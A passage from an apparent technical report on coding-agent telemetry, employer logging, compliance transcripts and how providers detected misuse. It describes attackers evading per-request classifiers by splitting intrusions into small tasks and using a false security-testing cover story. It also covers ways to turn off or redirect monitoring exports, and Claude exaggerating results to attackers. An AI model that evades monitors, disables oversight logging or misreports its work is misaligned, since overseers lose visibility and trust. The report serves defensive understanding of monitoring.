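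Anthropic could therefore identify a public repository from its hash, unless Claude Code mixes in a secret value that neither analysis mentions. There is no evidence that Anthropic tries to do this. A private address that outsiders can't guess is much better protected. Sending a hash technically keeps the promise, but it gives developers less privacy than sending nothing.

### Whether the opt-out works

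Claude Code's settings menu has no switch for turning off telemetry. *Telemetry & Privacy Analysis* overstates this by saying that people who connect directly to Anthropic cannot disable the company's event logging, since it also lists a global telemetry opt-out as an exception. Rakutko says that `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` turns off every telemetry service in the code.

Both analyses are based on reading the code. Pye tested the opt-out by observing network traffic from version 1.0.85 with `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` and `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING` both set, and reports Statsig traffic only for the default run. This test predates the Datadog captures. The evidence that the opt-out works is good, but for current versions it comes from the code and Anthropic's documentation.

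In Pye's opted-out run, a request to the model still included a session ID and the same account ID that appears in the default run's telemetry. Opting out therefore stops the stream of events, but Anthropic can still link each prompt to an account.

Rakutko found no mention of `DO_NOT_TRACK` in the code and concluded that Claude Code ignored it. Anthropic now lists the variable alongside `DISABLE_TELEMETRY`, so the company probably added support after the version Rakutko read. `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` is the safer choice for older versions.

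### What users lose by opting out

Users noticed that disabling telemetry removed features before Anthropic published its long list of them. *Fix*, a user's instructions for patching versions 2.1.76 and 2.1.77, reports that `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` removed both Remote Control and the one-million-token context window, which lets the model work with much longer conversations. Anthropic's documentation confirms the loss of Remote Control, but only *Fix* reports the loss of the context window.

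The patch's author says it restores the features while keeping telemetry off. If so, Anthropic could separate the two. Anthropic's changelog lists another variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS`, but like `DISABLE_GROWTHBOOK`, it disables feature flags and leaves telemetry on.

Opting out of telemetry also appears to have made caching worse for a time. The Claude Code Changelog, a podcast about the program's releases, says that people who had set `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` got a five-minute cache instead of the intended one-hour cache, and that Anthropic fixed the bug. The likely cause is that a feature flag controlled the longer period. If a developer with a 120,000-token conversation stopped for twenty minutes to review a change, the five-minute cache would expire and the server would have to process the whole conversation again, which costs more than reusing its earlier work. This finding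 also comes from a single source.

When Pye blocked Google's telemetry address at the firewall, Gemini CLI kept working but made over a hundred more telemetry requests. It tried to send about 150 times its normal volume of telemetry, almost twice the volume of its requests to the model. The proxy stopped all of it, so the wasted traffic stayed on the local network.

Claude Code saves telemetry that it can't deliver. According to *Telemetry & Privacy Analysis*, version 2.1.88 sends events in batches of up to 200 every ten seconds, tries a failed batch up to eight times with growing delays, and stores failed events in `~/.claude/telemetry/`. If a company firewall blocks the events, a laptop could therefore send some of them later from a home network. Setting `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` before starting Claude Code should prevent this, because the program then has no new events to save.

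## Logs that employers collect: OpenTelemetry export and compliance interfaces

An employer can collect a much fuller record of its developers' sessions than the usage telemetry sent to the provider. With OpenTelemetry export, the coding agent sends records to a collector that the employer runs. The employer can also use a compliance interface to download logs or transcripts that the provider holds. Both methods can capture source code, and both record what employees type and when.

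### Switching on OTel export

To start export in Claude Code, an administrator sets `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY` to 1, chooses exporters for metrics and events, and supplies the collector's address and protocol. By default, Claude Code sends metrics every 60 seconds and events every five seconds, according to the September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Monitoring*. Traces are in beta and must be turned on separately. In Codex, `exporter` under `[otel]` in `config.toml` controls events and `trace_exporter` controls traces. In Gemini CLI, `telemetry.enabled` turns on export, but the default target is a collector on the developer's machine, so an employer that sets only that option receives nothing.

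Metrics are enough for an employer that wants to track spending. Claude Code counts sessions, tokens, commits, pull requests and lines of code, and estimates the cost of each request. A security team needs events, because each event records a single step of the agent loop.

The table shows what the main events contain when export is on and all other settings are at their defaults. It is based on documentation from November 2026 for Claude Code, May and June 2026 for Codex, and 2025 and 2026 for Gemini CLI.

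| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt submitted | `claude_code.user_prompt` | `codex.user_prompt` | `gemini_cli.user_prompt` |
| Model request | `claude_code.api_request` | `codex.api_request` | `gemini_cli.api_request` |
| Tool decision | `claude_code.tool_decision` | `codex.tool_decision` | A field of `gemini_cli.tool_call` |
| Tool result | `claude_code.tool_result` | `codex.tool_result` | `gemini_cli.tool_call` |
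| Identity | Email address, account, organisation and session IDs | Conversation ID; OpenAI lists no name or email address | Email address, if signed in |
| Prompt text | Left out | Left out | Included |
| Tool arguments | Left out | Not among the fields OpenAI lists | Included |
| Tool outputs | Left out | A snippet | Left out of the tool event |

Gemini CLI is the only one of the three that exports prompt text by default. Setting `logPrompts` to `false` appears to leave the arguments in the tool event, which can include shell commands and the text of an edit.

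OpenAI says Codex's `codex.tool_result` event includes a snippet of tool output. The June 2026 configuration reference lists a setting for logging prompts but none for tool output. An employer that leaves `log_user_prompt` at `false` to protect its developers may therefore still collect part of what their commands print, including any password in a test log.

Claude Code leaves out the most by default, but an administrator who changes the settings may collect more than intended. Turning on `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` also logs the text of the model's replies unless the administrator sets `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` to 0. According to Anthropic, the prompt event has carried the same text in two fields, `prompt` and `prompt_text`, since version 2.1.287, so a company whose collector deletes only `prompt` will still store the text in `prompt_text`.

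The identity fields depend on the sign-in method. Developers signed in to a Claude account appear under their email address. Anthropic says that developers who use an API key, Amazon Bedrock or a similar service are identified only by an installation ID and a session ID. The employer then has to add a name, for example by setting `OTEL_RESOURCE_ATTRIBUTES` separately for each user. Claude Code labels events with the repository only if the administrator turns that on.

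Claude Code sends its OTel records only to the employer's collector. However, when tracing is on and Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic, it attaches a trace identifier to each model request so the customer's trace can be linked to the one on Anthropic's servers. The identifier contains no code or prompt text.

### One edit and one command

Suppose Maria, a developer, has a Claude Code session open in which the agent has already read `auth.ts`. She types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The agent edits the file and runs `npm test`, and she approves each step. Claude Code exports nine events, excluding start-up events and background requests and assuming that only the last reply contains text. Content logging in the right-hand column refers to `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` and `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`.

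| Event | With content logging off | Added with content logging on |
|---|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | Length: 32 characters | The prompt |
| `api_request` (three) | Model, token counts, estimated cost, duration | Nothing for this task |
| `tool_decision` for the edit | Tool name `Edit`; Maria accepted it | Nothing |
| `tool_result` for the edit | Success, duration, sizes of input and result | The file path, the old text and the new text |
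| `tool_decision` for the command | Tool name `Bash`; Maria accepted it | `npm test` |
| `tool_result` for the command | Success, duration, sizes of input and result | `npm test`, with its description and time limit |
| `assistant_response` | Length of the reply | The reply |

With content logging off, an investigator can tell when Maria submitted a short prompt, that she approved one file edit and one shell command, and that both succeeded. A shared prompt ID links the nine events. But the investigator can't tell which file changed or what the command was, so `npm test` looks the same in the logs as a command that uploads a customer database.

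With `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` on, the investigator has the request, the file, the command and Maria's approval. Claude Code truncates each tool argument to 512 characters and the whole set to about 4,000, so a small edit is logged in full but a long one only in part. These limits don't apply to the full shell command. The setting puts source code in the employer's logs, although its name suggests that it adds only metadata.

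Neither setting records what `npm test` printed. To get that output, the employer needs traces with `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` on, but those omit the output of any call that raises an error. This limits their use in investigations, where failed commands are often the ones of interest.

The most complete option, `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES`, exports each model request and reply except for the model's reasoning, which Claude Code always removes. Because every request includes the conversation so far, the log repeats earlier messages. At four characters per token, the fourth request in the first section's `auth.ts` example is about 59,000 characters, not counting tool definitions. Claude Code truncates each body at 61,440 characters by default, so it would shorten most requests in a longer session.

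An administrator can instead have Claude Code write the bodies to files without truncation. The fifty-request session described in the first section would then leave about 13 MB of plaintext on the developer's machine, with the same source files repeated dozens of times. The exported events contain only the paths of the body files, so the employer has to collect the files separately.

For the same task, an employer using Codex's defaults would see the length of Maria's prompt and a snippet of the test output, so it might learn which tests ran without learning what she asked for. With Gemini CLI's defaults, it would see her prompt and the command.

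### Setting the configuration centrally

An employer can't rely on every developer to set a dozen variables correctly, so Anthropic provides managed settings that override a developer's own. An administrator can deliver them from the Claude admin console, through an operating-system policy, or in a file on disk. Claude Code fetches settings from the console at startup and refreshes them hourly. Managed settings can also be stored in the per-user part of the Windows registry, but Anthropic warns that changing them there needs no administrator rights, so this location suits defaults better than enforcement.

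OTel lets users set a general collector address for all data and a specific one for logs, metrics or traces, and the specific address overrides the general one. Before version 2.1.217 of Claude Code, a developer could therefore send logs elsewhere by setting the logs address, even if the employer had fixed the general one. Claude Code now deletes the developer's specific addresses at startup when managed settings contain a general one.

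A developer can still turn off a type of data by setting its exporter to `none`, unless the administrator also sets `OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER` and the equivalents for metrics and traces in the managed settings.

For Codex, Vaughan recommends placing the OTel settings in `/etc/codex/managed_config.toml` and gives an example that he says makes every session send traces to the company's collector. The example needs correcting because it names the `otlp-http` exporter without the collector's address, which OpenAI's own examples include, and sets `exporter`, which covers events, instead of the separate key for traces.

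Gemini CLI reads a system-wide settings file that overrides user and project settings. But environment variables and command-line options override that file, so developers can use them to bypass its settings.

#### Why a repository can't configure Codex's export

Codex ignores any `otel` section in a project's configuration file, even if the developer has marked the project as trusted. OpenAI groups `otel` with settings that could redirect credentials or run telemetry commands on the machine.

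Without the rule, an attacker could simply publish a useful repository whose configuration names their own server as the collector and sets `log_user_prompt` to `true`. Once a developer cloned the repository, trusted it in order to use its build settings, and started work, Codex would send the attacker every prompt, along with snippets of command output. The trust question would offer little protection, because few people would expect that trusting a project means sending their prompts to its author.

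Claude Code follows a similar rule, but a repository can still turn off a type of export unless the managed settings, or the environment that launched the program, set that exporter. Codex ignores the whole section, so a repository can't do this. In Claude Code, a contractor could commit a file that turns off the logs for everyone who works on the project. An employer can prevent this by setting the exporters in the managed settings.

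### What the export misses

With OTel export, the tool being monitored writes its own logs. Managed settings don't apply on machines the employer doesn't manage, such as personal laptops. If a developer runs the tool on one of these, or installs a modified copy, the employer's collector receives whatever that copy sends, which may be nothing.

Ordinary faults also leave gaps. Some collectors require a password that changes regularly, which Claude Code can fetch by running a script. If the script fails, the employer receives nothing more from that session until the script works again. Codex sends events in batches and empties its queue on shutdown, so a crash could lose the last few events, which may be the important ones.

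Cloud sessions need separate configuration because they never read the settings on a developer's laptop.

Claude Code provides some help finding gaps. From version 2.1.274, it exports an event that shows which managed settings a session loaded, so an administrator can look for machines whose settings came from an unexpected source. It also sends an event each time it cleans up old local transcripts, with the retention period and the number of files it failed to delete. But a machine that sends nothing looks the same as one that nobody is using. To tell them apart, an administrator would have to compare the logs with another source, such as billing records.

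A more basic limit is that an investigator can learn little about a command's effects from its text. `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration assigns to `test`, which might be a few checks or a script that deletes a directory and contacts an outside server. Claude Code records the same command in either case. It also doesn't pass its OTel settings to the programs it starts, so those programs don't report to the collector unless someone configures them separately. An investigator needs other security software, such as an endpoint monitor, to see which files those programs touch and which connections they open.

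The events also don't always show whether the developer or the agent initiated an action. In a normal session, Claude Code records the developer's identity on every action, including those the agent initiated. The `tool_decision` event distinguishes an approval at a prompt from one that came from a setting, but the label `config` covers project settings, company policy, automatic approval and permission the user gave earlier in the session. A `user_prompt` event doesn't prove that somebody typed a prompt, because Claude Code also logs one for turns it starts on its own.

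An employer that doesn't want to depend on the client can route requests through its own gateway. Anthropic recommends one for companies that need a log of every request. A gateway can log requests whatever the local settings are, if the developer uses it, but it also can't log what happens on the developer's machine.

### Transcripts held by Anthropic

Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced on August 11, 2026, that Claude Enterprise customers could retrieve transcripts of local Claude Code sessions, in beta. Companies use such interfaces to conduct audits, find evidence for lawsuits (eDiscovery), and detect sensitive data where it shouldn't be.

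The Compliance API needs no extra software on the laptop, because each request already contains the whole conversation. If a company has enabled the API, Anthropic saves those requests and replies and reconstructs the transcript from them. Deleting the local transcript doesn't affect this copy, and turning off OTel export doesn't stop the collection.

The transcript of Maria's session would contain her prompt, the edit, the `npm test` command, the test output and the final reply. It would also contain the text of `auth.ts`, which the agent read earlier in the session. By default, the interface shortens each tool input and each text entry in a tool result to 10,000 bytes, but a reviewer can ask for up to about 1 MiB. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* warns that nothing masks credentials or personal data in this text.

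The transcript leaves out the model's reasoning, the system prompt, images and PDFs. It also lacks data that OTel export provides, including the cost of each request, the type of terminal and the directories in use. It doesn't show anything on the device that the session never sent to the model. An employer that wants both the conversation and the approvals needs to collect both the transcript and the OTel export.

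#### Sessions that Anthropic doesn't capture

As of November 2026, Anthropic captured local sessions only while the user was signed in with a Claude Enterprise account. That leaves out:

- sessions that use an API key from the Claude Console;
- sessions on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry;
- Claude Code sessions in the cloud;
- sessions under zero data retention.

The exclusion of API keys is the easiest to trigger by accident, because Claude Code uses the key in `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` for scripts even when the developer has signed in to an account. A company could have complete transcripts of its developers' interactive work but none from their overnight scripts. OTel export would still cover those scripts, though without the developer's email address.

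#### Six years by default

Anthropic stores captured local sessions for six years. If the organisation has set its own finite retention period for chats or for all data, that period applies instead, whether longer or shorter. Anthropic still gave this rule in December 2026, with an exception for organisations set up to handle US health records under HIPAA, whose transcripts it keeps for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Visibility what you can measure*, the shortest period a customer can choose is 30 days.

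Maria's session on September 1, 2026 would therefore remain available until September 1, 2032, if her employer had enabled the interface and not changed the retention period. That is about 73 times the standard 30 days for commercial customers. Long retention is useful because lawsuits and regulatory inquiries often concern events several years old. But a company might enable the interface for a single audit without noticing that doing so also keeps everyone's sessions for longer.

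Anthropic says that when a customer changes the retention period, the interface immediately stops returning transcripts older than the new period, but each message stays in storage for the period in force when Anthropic captured it. Taken literally, this means that a company that shortens its period from six years to one can no longer retrieve transcripts more than a year old through the interface, while Anthropic keeps storing them for the rest of the six years. A company that shortens the period to have data deleted should ask Anthropic to confirm what happens to the existing copies.

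The retention period also runs separately for each request. If a developer keeps one session going for months, the earliest requests expire first, and the start date shown in the interface becomes later. A reviewer who relies on that date could conclude that the session began later than it did.

### OpenAI's and Google's equivalents

OpenAI offers its Compliance Platform to ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers. It added Codex usage logs on December 11, 2025, according to OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*, and delivers them within minutes as immutable files. Vaughan reports that the Codex export includes the text of prompts and replies, the user, the time, the model and token counts. OpenAI's *Governance* mentions logs and metadata for Codex activity in more general terms, so a customer that needs the full text should check a sample before relying on the export.

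As the Codex section noted, the compliance logs leave out sessions that use an API key. OpenAI avoids this gap for its own staff. *Running Codex safely* explains that the company requires them to log in through ChatGPT and ties their access to its enterprise workspace, which puts their Codex activity in those logs.

OpenAI's interface differs most from Anthropic's in retention. OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days and tells customers who want them for longer to download them continuously, whereas Anthropic keeps transcripts for six years once a company enables its interface. If a company using OpenAI's interface discovers a problem six weeks after it occurred and hasn't been downloading the logs, the relevant ones will be gone.

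| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Claude Enterprise | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| Sessions covered | Local Claude Code sessions with an Enterprise sign-in | Codex sessions with a ChatGPT sign-in |
| API-key sessions | Left out | Left out |
| Default retention | Six years | 30 days |
| Changing the period | The customer can set its own, from 30 days | The customer downloads the logs and stores them itself |

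The shorter retention period is safer for privacy only if the employer lets the logs expire without downloading them. Once it downloads them, it can keep them for as long as its own policy allows. The same is true of transcripts from Anthropic and of everything in an OTel collector.

OpenAI also provides simpler statistics for managers who don't need to read prompts. In June 2026, it described an interface for downloading daily figures and a dashboard that shows daily users of each Codex product.

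Google's documentation for Gemini CLI describes no comparable store of transcripts. The closest option is for an employer to export OTel data to its own Google Cloud project, where it sets the retention period. Administrators can also have Google Cloud log prompts and responses from Gemini Code Assist, but it isn't clear whether this covers terminal sessions. If it doesn't, an employer using Gemini CLI needs a gateway to get a record that doesn't depend on the program on the developer's machine.

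### The employees in the logs

These logs can reveal much more about a developer than their code. Timestamps show when someone starts work, takes a break and stops. Claude Code's active-time metric separates the time a developer spends typing and reading from the time the program spends working. A developer might write bluntly about a colleague or manager in a prompt, or mention a medical appointment while explaining why a task is urgent. Transcripts can also contain customers' personal data, as the sample record in the Gemini CLI section did.

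The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires employers to have a legal basis and a specific purpose for monitoring, tell employees about it, collect only the data that the purpose requires, and keep that data no longer than necessary. Consent is rarely a sound legal basis, because an employee can't easily refuse. Employers must also write an impact assessment if the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to people. The UK data protection regulator's 2023 guidance on monitoring workers applies similar principles.

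The closest court precedent is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), in which the European Court of Human Rights considered an employer that had read an engineer's messages on a work Yahoo Messenger account and then dismissed him. The court found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy. They should have asked whether the company had told him in advance that it might read the content of his messages, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. A prompt to a coding agent is normally about work, so an employer has a stronger case for reading it than for reading private messages. Whether a less intrusive method would work still matters, and for cost control, collecting only metrics is plainly such a method.

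In Germany, a works council, which represents staff, has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. OTel export with email addresses is very probably such a technology, even if the employer intends only to track spending. US law is generally more permissive. New York requires private employers that monitor email or internet use to give new employees written notice, but doesn't limit how much they collect.

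None of these rules was written for coding agents, so applying them to agent logs is partly inference. Six years is the hardest setting to defend under the GDPR. An employer in a regulated industry may have a legal duty to keep records that long, but following the provider's default does not count as a purpose for keeping them. An employer that shortens the period to comply with the GDPR also faces the uncertainty described above about copies Anthropic has already stored.

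Employers can collect less without giving up the logs. Setting `OTEL_METRICS_INCLUDE_ACCOUNT_UUID` to `false` removes account IDs from Claude Code's metrics, but Anthropic leaves it to customers to remove email addresses in their own collector or database. An administrator who changes only that variable can therefore still be recording data that identifies everyone by email address. A company can also keep content logging off for most staff and turn it on for a team that handles sensitive systems, after telling the people concerned.

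Who can read the logs matters as much as what employers collect. Anthropic's list of local sessions can't be filtered by user, so a reviewer investigating one developer also receives the session times of all the others, though not their transcripts. Records keep a person's user ID even after they leave the company and their account is deleted. OpenAI logs every authenticated request to its compliance interface, but an employer that copies the data to its own systems has to keep its own record of who reads the copy.

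## What providers have learned from the transcripts they keep

Providers also study the sessions they store to find misuse and to learn how people use the tools for ordinary work. Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of both, so there is much less evidence about what OpenAI or Google has learned from Codex and Gemini CLI sessions.

### An extortion operation in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to break into organisations, copy their data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic calls the operator GTG-2002 and doesn't say how many accounts were involved.

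Analysts seem to have found this operator without an automated alarm. Anthropic says it identified the actor in another case through "ad hoc threat hunting", as in "the first case", presumably this one. Threat hunting means searching for suspicious activity without waiting for an alert. Anthropic doesn't say what the analysts searched, but they needed records of past activity, which could have been stored conversations or just the results of earlier automated checks.

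The investigators plainly had the text of the sessions. Anthropic describes the attack instructions and the cover story about authorised security testing that the operator kept in `CLAUDE.md`, the file of project notes that Claude Code sends to the model. It also describes how Claude Code sorted the stolen data and drafted ransom notes. Anthropic published simulated excerpts instead of the originals, so readers can't compare the two.

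The count of 17 victims covers "just the last month", about the length of Anthropic's standard 30-day retention period. This may be a coincidence, since a safety flag can lengthen retention. But if the retention period limited the count, the operation could have had earlier victims whose records had expired.

Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical details with partners and began building a classifier for this kind of activity. A classifier automatically sorts text into categories, such as permitted and prohibited.

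Other cases in the report began with different evidence. In October 2024 Anthropic banned two of the four accounts that a North Korean group had just opened. The group was using internet addresses and domains that security researchers had already published, and it abandoned the other two accounts. No one had submitted a prompt, so retention made no difference.

Anthropic used public reports and intelligence from partners to trace a second North Korean network, whose members held remote programming jobs under false identities. It then sorted the accounts' activity by subject and found that 61 per cent was front-end development and 10 per cent was interview preparation. This breakdown must have come from the content of the conversations.

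A Chinese group's campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government systems lasted nine months. Anthropic doesn't explain how it reconstructed activity that far back. It may have kept flagged conversations for longer, or had only account records for the early months.

### An espionage campaign split into small tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a larger operation, which the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. During a ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought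 this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. The report again gives no number of accounts.

The group's own software divided each attack into small jobs, such as testing whether a password worked, assigned them to separate Claude agents, and kept track of the whole attack. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators also posed as employees of security companies.

Live classifiers check each request as it arrives. Claude Code resends the conversation each time, so a classifier can normally use the earlier work in a session as context. Splitting the attack across sessions removes much of that context. To see the whole operation, a provider has to connect the sessions through stored text or shorter records such as classifier scores.

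Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but it doesn't name the signal that triggered detection. From the pace, volume and pattern of requests, it estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which is too fast for someone typing. Far more data also went into the model than came out as text, so Anthropic concluded that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person.

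Anthropic could have measured the pace and the data volumes from metadata, meaning records about requests, such as their time and size, without their content. But a company running many agents overnight for legitimate work could produce a similar pattern. The percentage is also hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't define a unit of work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The human share of the time was therefore between about 1 and 14 per cent, but it included the decision to attack.

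Even complete transcripts would have been unreliable evidence of what happened to the victims. Claude often exaggerated its results to the attackers, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. An investigator therefore has to check any break-in reported in a transcript against other evidence.

After the investigation, for which its analysts used Claude extensively, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping earlier detection of autonomous ones.

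### Misuse reports in 2026

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards found some of them and human investigators found others. About 80 per cent of the 832 had misused Claude Code. The study included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so this figure is not the rate for all the accounts Anthropic banned.

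Anthropic summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, producing 13,873 observations. The share of accounts it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 of the catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. It differed from them in how it chained the techniques together, so a system that only listed the techniques in each request could have missed it. Anthropic has since given its most capable models live checks that block individual requests for activities such as ransomware development, and it is developing signals for longer chains of autonomous work.

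Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. One case concerns GTG-20006, a group whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage. Its members wrote Claude Code skills to automate much of their work. When a security product recognised their malware, their agents rebuilt it. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It says it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence where appropriate, but doesn't say how many accounts were involved or when it noticed them.

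OpenAI has published similar cases, but those from October 2025 concern ChatGPT accounts rather than Codex. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the email address behind at least one account matched an address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. In a second case, OpenAI connected accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel. It banned the accounts in both cases. OpenAI made these connections from account details and outside evidence, but it also describes what the users asked the model to do, which requires access to the content of their conversations.

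OpenAI and Anthropic have drawn different lessons from their records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024 and concluded that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods without gaining new offensive abilities. A month later, Anthropic called GTG-1002 a "fundamental shift". Each conclusion could be correct for that company's own customers.

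OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different models for different parts of an operation. Even a provider with perfect records of its own sessions could therefore have a record of only part of an attack.

### What outsiders can check

The National (2026) quoted a user on X who complained that Anthropic's September claims "cannot be verified" and that the media repeated them without asking meaningful questions. The complaint applies more strongly to the GTG-1002 report, because Anthropic names no victims in it and lists no internet addresses or malware samples that other companies could look for in their own logs. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in appearing capable and vigilant.

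Anthropic says it publishes these reports because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse and because they help other developers and governments recognise similar patterns. These reasons explain the decision to publish but don't address the objection.

Some claims can be checked. In one case from August 2025, malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, within two hours of Claude generating the code. Anthropic's September 2026 report names the malware that GTG-20006 used and notes that Microsoft had published its own account of how the group attacked hotel Wi-Fi users. WDBO, a Florida radio station, said the report also included snippets of prompts and malicious code.

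This evidence supports the claim that the attacks took place, but it is weaker support for claims about how much of the work the model did. Only the transcripts could settle those claims, and publishing them in full would expose the victims' data and show other attackers how to carry out similar attacks.

### Analysing conversations without reading them

Most stored sessions belong to people who have done nothing wrong, and researchers need a way to study them without reading private code. Anthropic built a tool for this called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, which it describes as distilling conversations into abstract topic clusters.

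In outline, the analysis works as follows:

1. A model reads a transcript and answers set questions, such as what the user was trying to do.
2. The system groups similar answers and describes each group in general terms.
3. It removes groups that contain too few cases or customers.
4. Researchers receive the descriptions and totals.

The `auth.ts` session might be counted in a group called "fixing failing tests". If the method works, the code and the client's name don't reach the researchers.

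The protection limits what people see but doesn't restrict what the model processes. Anthropic also uses Clio for more than anonymous statistics. It found the developer behind the VirusTotal samples through Clio, so it must have had some way to trace a pattern to an account. The research version's rule of removing small groups would hide a lone malware developer, so the version used for safety presumably works differently.

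Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a spring 2026 pilot that let three outside institutions design their own studies of Claude use. They were a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). According to a news item on Webull, the institutions received aggregated results instead of conversations, Imperial College London audited the privacy protections, and Anthropic acknowledged that the process was slow and expensive. Anthropic still holds the data, and the pilot can't help much with checking misuse reports, because their claims concern particular accounts.

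### Two studies of coding sessions

Anthropic has published two large studies that cover Claude Code. The first also draws on data from its public API, which customers use to run their own agents.

| | Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) | Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Published | February 18 | June 16 |
| Sample | 998,481 API tool calls; samples of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, turns and interruptions | About 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people |
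| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | October 2025 to April 2026 |
| Method | Timing data, plus a model's judgements of tool calls and sessions | A model's judgements of transcripts, checked against telemetry |
| Stated gaps | Anthropic's traffic only; no way to link API requests into sessions; small groups removed | Non-interactive sessions; what happened to the code afterwards |

#### How long the agent works alone

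The February study measured the length of turns, the periods between Claude starting work and stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for problems instead of approving each step. It adds that they may also take on harder tasks, which would need more intervention.

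Measuring these durations and approvals doesn't require storing prompts. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* took similar measurements from Claude Code's OpenTelemetry export and GitHub data. Explaining why users interrupted, however, required transcript content. A model that read the interruptions classified 32 per cent as users supplying missing context or corrections, and 17 per cent as reactions to slow or excessive work.

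Claude rated individual tool calls made by agents on the public API, and judged that 73 per cent had some human involvement and 0.8 per cent were irreversible. These figures are less certain than the sample size suggests, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none and couldn't distinguish a real action from a test. Anthropic's privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading the underlying data to settle doubtful cases.

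Anthropic also says it can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions. So for agents other than Claude Code, stored text alone doesn't show a chain of actions like GTG-1002's.

#### What transcripts reveal about the people

In the June study, a model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent over the seven months.

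The study also rated how well each user understood the task. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. Success counted as verified only if the transcript contained evidence of it, such as a passing test. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used the code. The model rated both expertise and success from the same text, so an articulate user might score better on both.

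The telemetry check was more solid. Telemetry recorded changed lines in more than 90 per cent of the sessions that the model classified as creating or changing code. This check works only for what telemetry can measure, so it can't be used to test a user's expertise.

The model also inferred the user's occupation in about 70 per cent of sessions, from project notes, file names, vocabulary and documents such as legal filings. Anthropic reports occupations only as group totals. It paraphrases and anonymises the example sessions it publishes, many of which come from a public dataset. Still, a provider could infer a developer's occupation even if they never mention it.

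METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a model to estimate how long the work in the transcripts would take without AI. METR told the model to leave out failed tasks, requests the user abandoned, and fixes for trivial bugs the agent had introduced. A count of sessions or changed lines would include much of that work.

#### Which customers are missing

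Neither of Anthropic's studies lists the customers it excluded. Based on how the services work, sessions under zero data retention should be absent from any analysis of stored transcripts, and sessions on Amazon Bedrock are probably absent too, because Amazon processes them.

The June study left out non-interactive use, which makes up a substantial share of activity. According to jc-aiwiki (2026), an unofficial summary, it also excluded third-party editors and software built on Claude Code. The results therefore describe people working with the agent more than they describe automated scripts.

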